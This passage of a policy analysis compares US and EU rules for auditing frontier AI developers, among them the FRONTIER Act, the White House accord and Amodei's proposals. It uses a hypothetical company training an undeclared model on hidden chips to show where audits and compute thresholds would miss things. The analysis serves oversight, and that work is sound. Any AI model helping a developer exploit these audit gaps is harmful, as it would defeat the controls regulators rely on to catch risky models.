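The text is less clear about which version of the yearly audit report officials receive. One clause gives them the redacted report, while another requires developers to send them an unredacted copy of anything they redact before publication.

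The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. People who wilfully violated such an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The department could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it. Raising it would exempt developers whose models are no longer close to the frontier. But if better algorithms let someone build a dangerous model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the department, unlike the EU, could not extend the duties to that developer.

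Even if the bill passed quickly, its audits would not come much sooner than those in Illinois. If it became law in January 2027, the first yearly audits would be due in January 2028. The largest developers would have a further year to hire a verifier, starting when the first suitable one is licensed.

### Support for the bill and objections to it

OpenAI supports the requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that promotes licensed verification, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weak safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. This criticism is reasonable because the bill, as introduced, lets verifiers recommend corrections but gives officials little power to require them outside an emergency.

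The main dispute is over preemption, where federal law overrides state law. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that, according to Trahan's office, the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It could therefore end the Illinois audits before the first one took place, although it would require its own audits instead.

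At a panel on 1 December, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia objected that preemption could stop states from responding to new risks. He said of a three-year preemption clause, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That clause comes from a discussion draft that the sponsors published in June. The bill introduced in July has no time limit, which strengthens his objection.

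Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued on the same panel that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses. That may be true of AI law in general, but the argument is weak here because very few small businesses train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a compromise that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her revisions would also widen independent verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, which is much of what Fathom asked for. The full text had not appeared by 29 November.

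The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a vote in December. A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then has to start again. Democrats will then control the House, and some may prefer to wait for stronger terms. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, would reject a bill that stopped states from going further, and is drafting his own bill on testing and audits.

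Rep. Ted Lieu has proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems. He introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered that attack. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. The attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

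### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September is one page long. It commits the six companies to four layers of control:

1. Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. Have an internal team check that this monitoring works.
3. Have an outside auditor or evaluator check it independently.
4. Have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

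The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that the accord does not define an independent auditor, set standards for the audit or require companies to publish the results. A company could hire a friendly auditor, allow little access and keep the report private without breaking the accord. The second and fourth layers might still help an honest company, because directors would hear bad news from people other than the managers responsible for the model.

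On 3 December, the Trump administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement issued afterwards. Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it would put the controls in place. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

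The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. That may be an advantage if they help write the standards, but they would then be assessing rules they helped design. The statement also describes the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", whereas the accord asks for a check on the company's controls. An auditor could, for example, test a chatbot without ever looking at how the company monitors its internal agents.

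Existing consumer protection law might put some pressure on AI developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the FTC will compel testimony and documents. A company that falsely claimed in public to have had an independent audit could conceivably face a deception case, but such a case would not require anyone to carry out an audit.

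By 1 August, the federal government had also completed a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, the administration would not comment on whether it would publish the document. Without the text, companies that had not been briefed on it could hardly judge what they would be agreeing to.

The accord acknowledges that its steps might later become law. The FRONTIER Act already contains versions of most of them, sets penalties, and gives the auditor a right of access.

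### Amodei's proposals for Congress

In his essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that voluntary measures are insufficient. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarises the five rules he wants in federal law:

1. Companies assess the risks before each new training run and before internal use, as well as before release, and publicly report serious incidents.
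2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test and audit models, and a regulator can block the release of a dangerous one.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with an employee's access, much as bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff.
4. The law restricts AI systems from building more powerful successors without human involvement.
5. The law slows the development of the most powerful models.

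Amodei's first rule would fill a large gap. State laws require a report on an individual model only when the developer releases that model, whereas this rule would make the developer examine a model before starting to train it. The third rule would turn Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges about embedded evaluators into a duty for their competitors as well.

For the fifth, Amodei describes two options. Congress could limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, or it could ban the training and use of models above a certain capability without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second. A regulator could enforce much of it by testing models, so it would have less need for a full account of each company's compute. But it can test only the models it knows about.

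He also proposes that a company wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve its successors. To enforce this wait, an auditor would need the reliable job log and complete chip inventory that Lifland calls for.

Amodei would let states set stricter rules and would not shield compliant companies from lawsuits. Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, that is, of wanting rules that mainly burden its rivals. In October, a leaked draft of a bill it had promoted in Congress added to the suspicion, and one of its lobbyists promised to revise the part on state laws. The company has an interest in such rules, since an established developer can afford compliance more easily than a new one. That interest is a reason to examine who would bear the cost of each rule, but it doesn't make an employee's access less useful to an evaluator.

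### Whether these rules would reveal what a company hides

| Instrument | An unreleased model | Internal deployment | An undeclared training run | An independent check of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the developer plans to sell it in the EU and reports it as required | Rarely, if the use is purely internal | Only if officials have reason to ask | Officials can demand the developer's records |
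| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Only if the company's own reports mention it | Partly, through those reports | Only if an employee reports it | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably, if staff use it for important work | Yes, in the yearly audit | Unlikely | Not required |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Depends on the audit the company orders | Depends on the audit | Unlikely | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, at the largest developers | Yes | Possible, if a verifier looks for one | Not required, but a verifier could ask for records |
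| White House accord | Only to the company's board and auditor | Only to the company's board and auditor | Unlikely | No |
| Amodei's proposals | Yes | Yes | Possible, through embedded evaluators | Mainly under the compute limit, which he does not favour |

Suppose Fennimore has grown large enough to fall under all of these rules and still has 4,000 chips in its subsidiary's name, which it uses to train an unannounced model. The EU requires notification if the model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP and Fennimore intends to put the model on the market. If Fennimore uses the model only for internal work that is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights, the AI Act mostly does not apply.

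The American texts apply mainly to models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Ninety days on the second cluster could add at most about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the definitions in California's law and the FRONTIER Act, the model would be covered if Fennimore had started from an earlier model already above the threshold, because further training adds to the same total. If Fennimore had started from scratch, the model would fall below the threshold, and an auditor checking the company's duties on frontier models would have little reason to ask about it.

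Internal deployment is easier to uncover because many employees know about it. Illinois, the FRONTIER Act and Amodei's proposals all deal with it explicitly. An auditor with access to staff and records could compare the list of models in use with the company's risk assessments, and would probably notice if any model lacked one.

An auditor has less to compare when a developer does not declare a run. Information about the run is most likely to come from an engineer who worked on it, so whistleblower protection may matter more here than the audit. California and Illinois both protect whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers, although it would let members of the public report critical safety incidents in confidence.

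None of these instruments requires a developer to keep a complete log of its compute, and none gives an auditor a right to records from the cloud provider, the chip seller or the power company. The EU comes closest to checking compute figures, because the Commission can demand the evidence behind them, but Article 91 directs those demands to the developer. The FRONTIER Act uses compute only as the threshold for deciding who falls under the law. Its registration statement covers a developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not its chips.

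A verifier might still use the bill's access clause to request the job log, arguing that the log is "reasonably necessary" because the verifier can't assess the risks of internal use without knowing what runs on the company's chips. If the developer refused, the verifier would have to describe the limitation in its report, and the developer could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The verifier would still have to learn that the subsidiary's cluster existed before it could request access to it.

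Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which is still only a framework for a bill, would address this problem differently. Chartered companies could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both. Every chartered developer would have to rent its compute from somebody else, who would hold a separate record of the chips and hours used. Forcing today's largest companies to split in this way would take a much bigger political fight than the one over audits.
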